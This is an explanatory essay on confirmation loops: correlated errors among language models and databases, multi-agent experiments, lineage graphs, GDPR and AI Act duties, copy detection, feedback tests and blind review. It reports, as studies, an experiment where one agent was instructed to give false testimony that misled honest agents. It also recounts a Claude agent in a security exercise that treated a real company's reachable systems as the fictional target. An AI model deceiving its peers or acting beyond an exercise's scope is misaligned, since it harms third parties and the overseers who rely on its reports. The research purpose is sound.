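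The effect on that evidence depends partly on how often the models fail on the same questions, which these percentages do not show. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated and they choose among the wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If they both fail on the same 12 per cent of the questions and give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those, that figure rises to about 9 per cent.

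Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when neither the company nor the architecture was the same. An organisation that picks the two best models to check each other may therefore get less independence than it expects. (Some of this could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models that both gave the right answer would then both count as wrong.)

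Models sold under different brand names can also behave almost identically. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, so it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself.

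They also simulated twenty firms that use randomly chosen language models to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of those applicants were presumably people any sensible firm would reject. Still, someone who saw twenty rejections could easily take them for twenty independent judgments.

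*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the best model can be identified only after the answers are marked. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but fifteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

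### When more agents help

Several agents can do much better than one if each has different information. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave groups of five agents 120 stories about an object that people move from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves and had to work out where the object ended up. Before the agents communicated, no group had a majority for the right place. After they shared and discussed what they had seen, 72.5 per cent of the groups did.

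The researchers then repeated the stories with one agent instructed to give false testimony. That agent and one other, which still told the truth, had seen the final move. The share of groups with a correct majority fell to 14.2 per cent, with the lying agent's vote excluded in both conditions. Most of the drop occurred as soon as the agents read the testimony. The discussion that followed mainly moved undecided groups to a wrong majority.

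Honest agents did much of the repeating. By the last round, the three agents who had not seen the final move endorsed the false witness's answer in 70.7 per cent of their statements and the truthful witness's in only 25.4 per cent. Agents who relied only on the false account had often heard it through others. By then it had passed through an average of 2.7 links, compared with 1.3 for the true account. Each link added another statement supporting the wrong place, although all these statements came from the same original account.

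The false account still misled groups when the agent who gave it left before the discussion. With one of the models, GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues found that groups reached a correct majority in 78 per cent of stories when the key witness left without testifying, but in 31 per cent when the witness left after giving false testimony. The groups therefore had enough evidence to find the answer without that witness, but one false statement stopped many of them from using it.

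Adding three observer agents who had seen none of the moves cut wrong majorities by 90 per cent, but it also made correct majorities less common. The observers made the groups more doubtful without helping them find the right answer. The extra doubt could still be worthwhile for a benefits agency that would otherwise stop an honest claimant's payments.

### From experiments to institutions

None of these studies traces a decision by a court, public agency or company to a confirmation loop among AI agents. Chen and colleagues state that they make no claim about how common false entries are in the memories of agents in use, and most of the other experiments used invented documents or material designed to mislead.

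The closest real event to a confirmation loop in this research is a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed and Hu and colleagues recount, involving one of its Claude agents in a cybersecurity exercise. The agent inferred that a real company was part of the exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and the agent could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. It treated a guess as fact, as in the first steps of a confirmation loop, but Hu and colleagues do not describe anyone repeating the guess and counting the repetitions as support.

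The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such loops are rare. A claimant who lost his payments would see the agency's letter, but normally not the agents' notes, searches and messages. Without those, neither he nor a court could tell whether five matching reports came from five investigations or from one reading of his bank statement.

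## Tracing a conclusion to its sources and withdrawing what rests on it

An officer who finds five matching reports in a file can judge how much evidence they provide by tracing each one back to what somebody originally observed. This lineage is usually drawn as a graph in which each point is an entry, a document or an observation, and an arrow runs from each point to anything a person or program made from it. A point with no arrows leading into it is an evidence root.

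The arrows can never lead back to where they started. This holds even when two offices keep updating their records from each other, because each update counts as a new entry with its own date, and nobody can make an entry from one that doesn't exist yet.

With such a graph, the officer can proceed as follows:

1. List every report that seems to support the conclusion.
2. Follow each report back to its evidence roots.
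3. Merge any roots that turn out to be the same document or observation.
4. Remove the machine's label and everything derived from it.
5. Ask what still supports the conclusion.

Merging the roots stops the officer from counting one piece of evidence twice. Removing the label tests how much the conclusion depends on the machine. If the label turns out to be sound, he can put it back and count it once.

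### A file with five entries

Suppose a claimant's file at the benefits agency contains five entries that all point to fraud:

| Entry | Made from | Evidence roots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fraud flag | Claim data | Claim data |
| 2. Housing office's high-risk rating | Entry 1 | Claim data |
| 3. Caseworker's letter calling him "known for irregularities" | Entries 1 and 2 | Claim data |
| 4. Inspector's note that he was working on a building site | Inspector's visit | Visit |
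| 5. Debt-collection department's summary, "suspected fraud" | Entries 3 and 4 | Claim data and visit |

The five entries come from only two sources. If the officer removes the flag, the rating and the letter go with it, but the inspector's note remains. The summary needs more care because part of it rests on the visit. The debt-collection department could rewrite it from the inspector's note alone, but the new version would add nothing to the note.

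To put figures on this, suppose that inspectors report seeing 40 per cent of fraudsters at work, and also 2 per cent of honest claimants, who may be helping a friend for nothing. The note then has a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with 8 for the flag. If the program's errors and the inspector's are unrelated, the probability of fraud is:

| What the officer counts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud |
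|---|---|---|
| The note, and the other four entries as if each were a separate flag | 81,920 | More than 99.9% |
| Each root once | 160 | 77% |
| The visit alone | 20 | 29% |
| The visit, and a corrected score that clears him | 4.4 | 8% |

The last two rows differ because setting the flag aside leaves the officer with no evidence from the program either way, while correcting it can provide new evidence. Suppose the agency learns that the undeclared bank account belongs to the claimant's father, scores the claim again and no longer flags it. The new result is evidence that the claimant is honest, since only 40 of the 8,860 unflagged claimants are fraudsters.

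The officer also has to ask why the inspector went to the building site. If the flag only decided whom he visited, what he saw there is still new evidence. But if he had read the flag, he may have been quicker to assume that a man carrying a plank was a labourer. Suppose this raised the share of honest claimants he reports from 2 to 8 per cent. The likelihood ratio of his note would then be 5, and the probability of fraud based on the note alone would be about 9 per cent.

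Whether the graph includes this influence depends on what an arrow means. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* draws an arrow when information from one point was available to whoever made the next. By that definition, a flag the inspector had read is a source of his note, and removing everything derived from the flag would discard a genuine observation. If an arrow instead covers only what he put in the note, the observation is kept but the graph doesn't show the flag's influence. It is better to record separately what an author used and what he had seen, so that the officer can keep the observation and give it less weight.

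### What an entry must store

None of this is possible if the entry contains only the word "flagged". The officer needs at least the following:

| What the entry stores | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rule, a model or a person made it | A scoring model | Telling an inference from an observation |
| Version and settings | Version 4, threshold 50 | Finding every flag from a faulty version |
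| Confidence | A score of 52 | Giving this flag its own weight |
| Date | 14 January 2026 | Judging whether the entry still holds |
| Inputs | The claim form and a list of bank accounts | Following the entry to its roots |
| What a human author had already seen | The inspector had read the flag | Judging whether a second opinion was blind |

A confidence score of 52 falls in the program's lowest band, where a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 2.8. With that ratio, the probability of fraud given both roots is 53 per cent instead of 77.

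*LP Mining with LP2Graph* (Maurischat, Bešinović and Färber, 2026) describes a similar record, designed for a catalogue of published mathematical models for rescheduling trains. The software labels the parts of each model, such as a constraint that keeps trains a safe distance apart. For each label, it stores the item, the level and dimension of the catalogue, the category and a confidence. It also stores whether a rule, a classifier or a person assigned the label, and which versions of the word list, classifier and collection of papers were used.

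These details matter because the classifier learns from its own answers. Fixed rules label the clear cases, and the classifier trains on those and labels the rest. The software automatically accepts the classifier's most confident answers unless they contradict a rule, and sends doubtful ones to a person. It then retrains the classifier on the enlarged set. Maurischat and colleagues recognise that this can amplify errors. They plan to test the labels after every round against a gold set of cases that people have labelled separately, and to return to an earlier version if accuracy falls.

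The list of stored fields includes neither a date nor the inputs to each label. The version numbers partly make up for this, since they identify the classifier and the collection it was working on. But tracing an error through a classifier is harder than tracing it through copies. If a wrong label enters the training set in the third round, every later classifier learns from it, so all their labels descend from it in the graph, although most would probably have been the same without it. It makes more sense to go back to the second round, retrain without the wrong label and see which labels change.

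The catalogue does not yet offer evidence that these precautions work. The researchers had automatically extracted 8,957 candidate models from 238 papers, but people had not finished reviewing the candidates. A demonstration used ten small built-in examples and left out the labelling stage.

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013, is a general standard for describing lineage in terms of *entities*, *activities* and *agents*. The fraud flag is an entity, the nightly scoring run that produced it is an activity, and the agency responsible for the run is an agent. PROV's standard relations can show that the run *used* the claim data, the flag *was generated by* the run, and the housing office's rating *was derived from* the flag. PROV also has terms for a primary source, a revision of an earlier entity and the moment when an entity stops being valid.

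Two offices that use PROV can join their graphs even if their software has nothing else in common. But PROV classes both guesses and observations as entities, so an agency that wants to tell them apart has to add its own categories.

### Typed lineage

In *Stored Is Not Supported*, Jun He and Deying Yu add such categories to the memory of AI agents. The same approach would suit an agency's files. Their test for independence, that two entries must each have an accepted root and share none, can be written with sets. If R(u) is the set of accepted roots of entry u, and R(v) is the set for entry v, the test is

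R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

The claimant's five entries form ten pairs, and only three of those pairs are independent: the inspector's note with the flag, with the rating and with the letter. The summary isn't independent of any other entry because it shares a root with each of them. The officer can therefore find at most two entries in the file that are independent of each other.

The lineage is "typed" because every entry also has a role. He and Yu use nine roles in three groups:

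| Group | Roles | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | A dated photograph, or the inspector's signed note |
| Derived | Calculation, interpretation, recorded belief | The total of a claimant's deposits |
| Unverified | Model's prior knowledge, unchecked search result, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | The fraud flag |

The inspector's note counts as an attributed report, because the system can confirm that he wrote it but not that he was right. Only something a device captured directly can count as an observed event.

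The most important rule for confirmation loops is that nobody may file a new entry in the groups for observed events or attributed reports if any of its inputs is unverified. An agent may turn a flag into a hypothesis about the claimant, but it may not record "has undeclared income" among the things people have seen or told the agency. The rule would prevent information from being lost when a program's inference and a caseworker's finding end up in the same field.

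The rule checks only an entry's immediate inputs, so by itself it would not stop a guess from becoming an interpretation and then a report. None of the role changes that He and Yu list would allow the step from interpretation to report, but an agency with its own list would need to check the whole chain.

The rule works better against repetition by machines, whose inputs a system can log automatically, than against repetition by people. If a caseworker reads the flag and then writes in a signed message that the claimant is committing fraud, the system can confirm that the message is hers and accept it as an attributed report. Unless someone has recorded that she had read the flag, the system treats her message as a new root, and it passes the independence test.

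He and Yu tested their software on 24 cases. In 5, the agent should have made its claim without qualification, and in the other 19 it should not have. These 19 unsafe cases included duplicates of one source, a chain of three derivations from one source, and entries whose original sources partly overlapped. The software allowed all 5 sound claims, blocked 17 of the unsafe ones, and reported conflicting evidence for the other two. A rule that accepted everything in memory let through all 19 unsafe claims, and one that checked only source tags let through 18.

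These results show only that the software follows its designers' rules in the cases they wrote for it, not how it would perform in a live system. The cases contained structured claims with their roots already listed, so the software did not have to find claims in ordinary writing or trace a graph. The software also did not include the checks on whether an observation came from its supposed source. A live system would have to do all of this, and an error at any stage could make two copies look independent.

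He and Yu have designed a fuller study but have not run it. They name three results that would count against their approach: the software misses too many claims written in ordinary language, it blocks too many sound claims, or a simpler rule works as well with less delay.

### What a lineage graph can miss

Reports with separate roots may still share a hidden cause. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out that lineage can prove that two reports share a source but can never prove that they don't. Suppose the agency's register has merged two men with the same name. The undeclared bank account belongs to the other man, and he is also the man the inspector recognised on the building site. Both entries are accurate but describe the wrong person. Nobody listed the register as a source for either entry, because everyone took the claimant's identity for granted.

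A language model also draws on its training text, which a graph of sources seldom includes. Two agents may read different documents about a well-known company and both fill a gap with the same mistaken newspaper story from their training.

People may also misreport where a conclusion came from. A caseworker who has to show that she made her own enquiries has a reason to write "confirmed by telephone" when she only reread the flag. A rule that rewards independent sources makes this more tempting, so an agency with such a rule should check a sample of entries against telephone records or visit logs.

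More often, an entry's lineage will be missing. Under He and Yu's test, an entry with no accepted root cannot corroborate anything. That is a sensible precaution against copied suspicions, but it can also exclude an unsigned note recording that the claimant brought in proof of his father's account. An agency should therefore hold evidence against a claimant to a stricter standard than evidence that gives it a reason to look again.

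Secrecy causes a similar difficulty, as it did with Britain's intelligence on Niger. An inspector with access to both files could confirm that they had no root in common without revealing what the roots were. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* treats proof of this kind as an open problem. (Where the records are missing altogether, statistical tests can sometimes detect a shared cause.)

### Withdrawing dependent entries

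When an entry turns out to be wrong, the agency has to trace everything that people or programs made from it. It should not withdraw all of these automatically, because some will have other support. Under He and Yu's approach, an entry keeps its standing if at least one set of sources sufficient to justify it contains nothing withdrawn.

Suppose the agency withdraws the claimant's flag, having already stopped his payments under its rule that two indicators must suggest fraud. The results are:

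| Entry or decision | What it needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Housing office's rating | The flag | The housing office withdraws it and assesses him again |
| Caseworker's letter | The flag or the rating | The caseworker writes to the landlord to retract it |
| Inspector's note | The visit | It stays |
| "Suspected fraud" summary | The letter or the note | It stays, but with the note as its only source |
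| Decision to stop payments | Both the flag and the note | The agency must decide again |

The agency should check each entry only after all its sources have been checked. If it checked the letter before the rating, the letter would seem sound because the rating still supported it.

The same method resolves the earlier example of the claimant whose fraud flag and housing rating kept each other in place after he had disproved the reason for the flag. In a graph with dates, the first flag leads to the rating, and the rating leads to the present flag. Once the agency withdraws the first flag, the rating is withdrawn too, which removes the points it added to his fraud score and brings the score below the threshold.

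The housing office can find the affected ratings only if it recorded which flag each one came from, and the agency must have kept a list of everyone who received the flag to warn the office. For the caseworker's letter, the list would have to include the landlord, who has no database to update.

Marking a wrong entry is usually better than deleting it. If the agency deletes the flag, the letter remains in the file with no visible source, and a later reader may take it for an independent finding. An AI agent may also infer a deleted rule again from the cases it decided under that rule. For these reasons, He and Yu add a new entry recording the withdrawal, so that nobody can use the old entry as support but anyone who finds a copy can see that it has been withdrawn.

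Keeping every old suspicion on file can conflict with a person's right to have data erased, and an agency that does so risks a fine like the Dutch tax authority's. One compromise that He and Yu describe is to encrypt the evidence and destroy the key when the evidence has to be erased. The agency could then keep a record showing only that an entry existed and which other entries depended on it. They caution that this may not satisfy European law, depending on the data and the circumstances, and their software does not implement it.

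### Legal duties to correct and to prevent feedback

Three articles of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, are directly relevant to withdrawal. Police forces investigating crime come under a separate directive. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed.

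This right is easier to use against a statement of fact than against a label. If the claimant is innocent, the entry "this claimant is a fraudster" is inaccurate, but "the program flagged this claimant on 14 January" is still accurate. An agency that stores only the word "fraud" leaves it unclear which of the two it means. The right to complete the data may then be more useful to him, because he can ask the agency to add that the account behind the flag belongs to his father.

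Article 19 requires an organisation that corrects or erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data describe asks, it must also name those recipients. The housing office would therefore learn that the agency had withdrawn the flag. Article 19 does not specify what the office must then do with a rating it calculated from the flag, although the GDPR's general requirement of accuracy applies to that rating too. An office that has not recorded which data it used for each rating may be unable to comply.

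Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

A company that only produces a label, such as a credit score, can be subject to EU restrictions on automated decisions even if someone else acts on the label. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

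A confirmation loop could make this protection harder to use. An officer with five matching entries can say that the program's flag was only one of several factors. If four of the five come from the flag, he has drawn strongly on it, but the claimant would need the entries' lineage to prove it.

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they come into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

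That duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into other products apply from 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The amending text published by the European Union also gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should plan to monitor their systems in use, which could include watching for feedback.

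Article 15(4) will cover only part of the problem even when it applies. It will not cover a program that stops learning once in use, even if many offices copy its flags, or an officer who counts those copies as separate evidence. It is also unclear how the article will treat a program that its developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version, although a false label can return just as easily that way.

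### Why known errors stay uncorrected

Finding an error does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Patent law scholar Janet Freilich describes this problem in ASBMB's *When authoritative sources hold onto bad data*. Scientists consult patents for technical details, but patents often contain errors and nobody can retract one. Other official sources also lack any means of correction, so information known to be wrong stays available without a warning, and readers trust it partly because a government published it.

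Where a procedure does exist, it often depends on the person the error harms. That person has the strongest reason to seek a correction but may not know that the entry exists, and cannot change it. The office that holds the entry may gain nothing by correcting it. Other offices that rely on the entry may not know whom to tell when they find a mistake, and public bodies seldom have much money or staff for correcting old information.

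Criminal records in the United States show how these difficulties combine. An error may begin in a government file and pass to private companies that sell background checks, or it may begin at a company that merges records from several places. A job applicant who gets one company's file corrected may still face the same error in another's. Applicants have few legal rights that would help them find all the copies.

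Better lineage would make corrections easier, but someone would still have to be responsible for them. The benefits agency is best placed to correct its own flags, because it knows how it made them and can keep a list of who received them. It could give every flag a named owner, require each recipient to confirm that it has acted on a withdrawal, and publish how many confirmations are overdue. A claimant would then need to prove his case only once, to the office that made the mistake.

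## Testing for independence when sources are not recorded

Many files don't record where their entries came from. An officer may find a claimant marked for fraud in two databases, with nothing to show whether one copied the other. The officer can still test whether the entries are independent, but comparing their wording, the most obvious method, is a poor way to do it.

### Why wording is a poor guide

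In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Marc Bara tested a program that groups reports with similar wording to estimate how many sources they came from. For each of 200 invented companies, a language model made four estimates of revenue, either all from one memo or each from a different memo. Bara then attached a short explanation to each estimate, using similar vocabulary for some sets of four and varied vocabulary for others.

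Varying the vocabulary raised the number of sources the program inferred by 1.425 on average. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which could easily have been chance. The program wrongly grouped 62 per cent of the pairs from different memos when their wording was similar, and wrongly separated 85 per cent of the pairs from the same memo when their wording varied. Making the program stricter or more lenient never brought the higher of these two error rates below 85 per cent.

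The experiment was deliberately artificial. Software filled in the explanations from fixed templates without reading the model's estimates or reasoning, so the text contained no trace of the memo behind it, and the figure of 0.040 was almost bound to be close to zero. The result shows how badly wording can mislead, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary documents reveal about their sources. A long passage that appears word for word in two letters is good evidence of copying, but different wording is hardly any evidence of independence, because a caseworker or a language model can easily rephrase a copy. The officer will usually learn more by comparing the facts in the two entries, especially the errors.

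### Shared errors

Two databases may both list a man as a former post office employee because he was one, but if he never worked there, their agreement is much harder to explain unless one copied the other or both copied a third. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a test. The test needs two sources that describe many of the same things, and at least a provisional view of which entries are true.

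Suppose the officer compares what two databases say about the last employer of ten claimants. The test sorts the ten pairs of entries into those that agree and are right, those that agree and are wrong, and those that differ. Each pair then multiplies the odds of copying by a fixed amount:

- agree and right: (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε)
- agree and wrong: (cn + ε − cε) / ε
- differ: 1 − c

Here ε is the chance that an original entry is wrong, n is the number of possible wrong answers, and c is the share of its entries that a copier takes from the other source. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues set ε at 0.2, n at 100 and c at 0.8. With those values, a shared right answer multiplies the odds by 1.2, a shared wrong answer by about 400, and a difference by 0.2. If the officer starts with a 20 per cent chance that one database copied the other, the results are:

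| The ten pairs of entries | Probability of copying |
|---|---|
| 8 agree and are right, 2 differ | 4% |
| 7 agree and are right, 1 agrees and is wrong, 2 differ | 93% |
| 6 agree and are right, 2 agree and are wrong, 2 differ | More than 99.9% |
| All 10 agree and are right | 61% |

The databases agree on eight employers in each of the first three rows, but a single shared mistake raises the probability from 4 per cent to 93. The last row is high because databases with this many errors would seldom both get all ten right. If only one entry in fifty were wrong, the same ten right answers would leave the probability at 23 per cent, barely above its starting value.

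Often nobody knows in advance which entries are true. Dong and colleagues deal with this by going back and forth between the two questions. Their example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about everyone, while sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, with one slip by source 5:

| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
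| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. The method first estimates the chance of copying from agreement alone, which gives 99 per cent for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5, but also 87 per cent for sources 1 and 2. It then reduces the weight of votes from likely copiers. For Halevy, the three votes for Washington count as 1.24 and the two for Google as 1.30, so Google narrowly wins. Judged against these provisional answers, sources 1 and 2 share only true entries, so the estimated chance that one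 copied the other drops to 18 per cent. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share mistakes, so the chance for each pair stays at 97 per cent or higher. The method gets four scientists right, and an extended version that also gives more weight to accurate sources gets the fifth, Carey.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops. They took the authors' names from the covers of 100 randomly chosen books and compared them with the names each method selected. A majority vote was right for 71 per cent of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83 per cent, and the best version, which also considered the shops' accuracy and similar spellings, reached 89 per cent. There were 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, and that version judged 508 of them likely to be dependent. The evidence for copying is indirect, because the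 researchers checked the author lists but not where the shops got them. Shops that many others seemed to have copied were not especially reliable, and a vote among the ten most copied was right for only 58 per cent of the books.

The test can give a false alarm when some mistakes are much more common than others. If half of all wrong entries name a claimant's previous employer because nobody updated the file, two independent databases will often make the same mistake. A shared error then multiplies the odds of copying by about 16 instead of 400. Two readers can also share unusual errors without copying, as when Bara's language model repeatedly misread the same memo. The officer would still be right to discount their agreement, but correcting one entry would not correct the other, whereas it might if one were a copy.

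The test can also miss copying that matters. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues added sources that all gave the same false answer to one question, and counted how many it took to defeat their method. Even 1,000 were not enough if they also copied everything else from one another. Six were enough if they copied only half of their entries and filled in the rest at random. Four were enough if they copied 80 per cent of their entries from a source that was right about everything else. A false fraud flag in an otherwise accurate database is much like that last case, because the copies will share no other errors that could reveal the copying.

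Flags are also poorly suited to this test, because a yes-or-no entry can be wrong in only one way. Even with two possible wrong answers, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by only 8. The officer should therefore look at details stored with the flag, such as addresses, dates and employers.

### Adding known noise

An organisation that runs a live program can test for feedback by experiment. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014) propose adding a small random amount to each prediction before publishing it, recording these amounts, and checking whether later predictions correlate with them. Because the amounts are random, any correlation beyond chance must come from feedback. The organisation does not need to know how its predictions get back into the program.

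Suppose the benefits agency tosses a coin for each of its 10,000 claimants and adds or subtracts one point from his fraud score before sending it to other offices. A month later it scores everyone again. For each claimant, let u be the amount added (1 or −1), s the new score, and e the new score the agency would have expected from the old, unaltered one. The estimated feedback is

b = Σ u(s − e) / Σ u²

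If the next scores are 0.3 higher than expected for claimants who were given an extra point, and 0.3 lower for those who lost a point, then b is 0.3. Each point the agency publishes therefore adds 0.3 of a point to the next score. An error in one month's score would fade over the following months, but it would never fade if b were 1.

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in b, is roughly

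(typical size of s − e) / (size of the noise × √number of claimants)

If new scores typically differ from the expected ones by 5 points, the standard error is 5 / (1 × 100), or 0.05, so 0.3 is far too large to be chance. Scores may differ by 20 points from one claimant to another, so without subtracting e, the standard error would rise to 0.2, which is too large to distinguish 0.3 from no feedback.

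An average can miss feedback that affects only a few people. In the earlier example, the agency flagged anyone who scored 50 or more, the housing office rated flagged claimants high-risk, and that rating added 15 points to their next fraud score. The noise would change the flag only for claimants within a point of the threshold. Among them, those given a point would later score about 15 points higher than those who lost one. But if only 74 of the 10,000 claimants were that close, b would be about 0.06, barely more than its standard error. Wager and colleagues therefore fit a curve that lets feedback vary with the size of the prediction and jump wherever the organisation suspects a threshold.

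Their pilot used about 100,000 records from a search engine that was about to connect the program more closely to other systems. The researchers added feedback to old records, rather than looking for it in the live system, and then tried to recover it. They added it through about half a dozen rules, such as increasing one of the program's inputs after a high prediction. The noise was small, typically moving a prediction of 50 per cent to 52.5 or 47.5. The estimated curve had about the right shape, even though the rules broke one of the method's assumptions. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew that feedback was there and roughly where to expect a jump.

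A positive result does not prove that a confirmation loop exists. An extra point might send an inspector to a claimant's home, where he finds real evidence of fraud that raises the next score. The noise would then have returned along with a new observation. A negative result does not rule out a loop either, since feedback may take longer than a month, or another office may round the score and lose the added point. The agency also cannot use its own later scores to detect copies that never return to it. To check whether the housing office relies on its flags, the agency would have to compare the noise with that office's ratings.

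Noise in a fraud score can leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas it does little harm in a search ranking. Of the 74 claimants near the threshold, about 18 would gain a flag by chance, nearly all of them honest, and about 18 would lose one. Less noise would affect fewer people, but halving it would require testing four times as many claimants for the same precision.

The agency could instead only lower scores, so that no one gained a flag by chance, and compare the claimants whose scores it lowered with those whose scores it didn't change. Some fraudsters would then go unflagged. It could also add a few invented claimants with distinctive scores and see where those scores turned up. That would reveal automatic copying without harming a real person, but it wouldn't show how caseworkers respond to a flag on somebody they have met.

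### Blind review

An organisation can test whether a person's confirmation of a program's answer is independent by hiding the answer from some reviewers. It takes a random sample of cases, gives some to reviewers who have seen the label and the rest to reviewers who have not, and compares the results. The blind reviewers need the whole file, because a selection made by the program could lead them to the same answer. The organisation should also mix in cases the program did not label. If the benefits agency sent out only flagged claims for review, even the blind reviewers would know that the program had flagged them.

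The clearest measurement from real work comes from firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. A second examiner often verifies the conclusion. According to a summary of the field study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* (2020), second examiners disagreed with 12.5 per cent of conclusions about the strength of the evidence when they knew the first examiner's conclusion, and with 42.3 per cent when they did not. Higher-status examiners were also more likely to have their conclusion reported as the final one.

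Seven in ten of the disagreements therefore disappeared when the second examiner knew the first one's answer. Some of those disagreements may have been the second examiner's mistakes. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) point out that nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so the study could not show whether blind verification is more accurate. The study does show that agreement from an examiner who knows the first conclusion is much weaker evidence than it appears. Scurich and Albright knew of no other empirical study of verification in firearms work.

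They also describe a 2023 test in which a company sent examiners a bullet from a known gun and four others to compare with it, none of which came from that gun. Examiners wrongly matched the three difficult ones 19 per cent of the time. One examiner who made this mistake had asked a colleague to verify his answer. The colleague knew his conclusion and agreed without further discussion.

The same thing can happen in real casework. In 2024, three examiners at the Rhode Island crime laboratory matched cartridge cases whose markings differed even in general type, which meant they could not have come from the same gun. Scientific American reports that non-blind verification made the problem worse. The examiners' agreement was a poor check on the mistake, although three signatures on a report look like three opinions.

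How many cases does a blind comparison need? To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| The agency's reviewers confirm 56% of flags when they see them and 20% when they do not | 25 |
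| Examiners disagree in 42.3% of blind reviews and 12.5% of others | 32 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 |
| 15% and 10% | 683 |

The first row uses the earlier example of a second officer who read files with the word "flagged" at the top. The agency could detect an effect that large with about 50 flagged files mixed with some unflagged ones. A small sample that shows no difference does not rule out a modest effect. Blind reviewers may also agree with the program because they share its tendencies, for instance if the agency trained it on the reviewers' past decisions.

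Sequential unmasking applies the same principle to everyday work and suits reviewers who must eventually see information that might sway them. A fingerprint examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down its features, and then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022) explains that she must document any change to her first analysis and that the procedure restricts which changes she may make. An expanded version also sets the order of the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts should begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, so a pathologist would start with the body.

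The FBI moved towards this order of work after its laboratory wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) quotes an account that attributes the change at least partly to official findings about circular reasoning in the case. Examiners risked finding features in the crime-scene print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's.

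At the benefits agency, an officer would read the claim, record his opinion, open the program's flag and then record whether he had changed his mind. The agency could count his first opinion as a second report, and use the changes to see how strongly flags influence its staff. The firearms study does not show how well this would work, because it measured the effect of hiding a colleague's conclusion, not the effect of revealing information in stages.

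### A gold set from outside the loop

None of these methods shows directly whether a program is right. For that, an organisation needs a gold set, meaning cases whose true answers somebody established without the program's help. The organisation keeps these cases out of the training data, runs every new version of the program on them and compares the error rates. With 1,000 honest claimants in its gold set, the benefits agency could usually estimate to within 2 percentage points what share of honest claimants the program wrongly flags.

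The simulated hospital described earlier shows why the answers in a gold set must come from outside the loop. The hospital tested its program on records the program had already altered, so its measurements did not show the rise in false positives. A gold set of patients whose outcomes dated from before the program would have revealed it. Keeping those patients out of the training data is equally important, because a program can improve on cases it has learned from while getting worse on new ones.

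The majority's answer is a poor substitute for the true one. In the 2023 firearms test, the correct answer for each of the four bullets was that it came from a different gun, but the company also accepted "inconclusive" for the difficult ones because it was the most common response. Scurich and Albright warn that if the majority is wrong, scoring by consensus can reward a shared error and penalise an examiner who gets the right answer. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the covers of the books, which did not depend on what the bookshops had copied.

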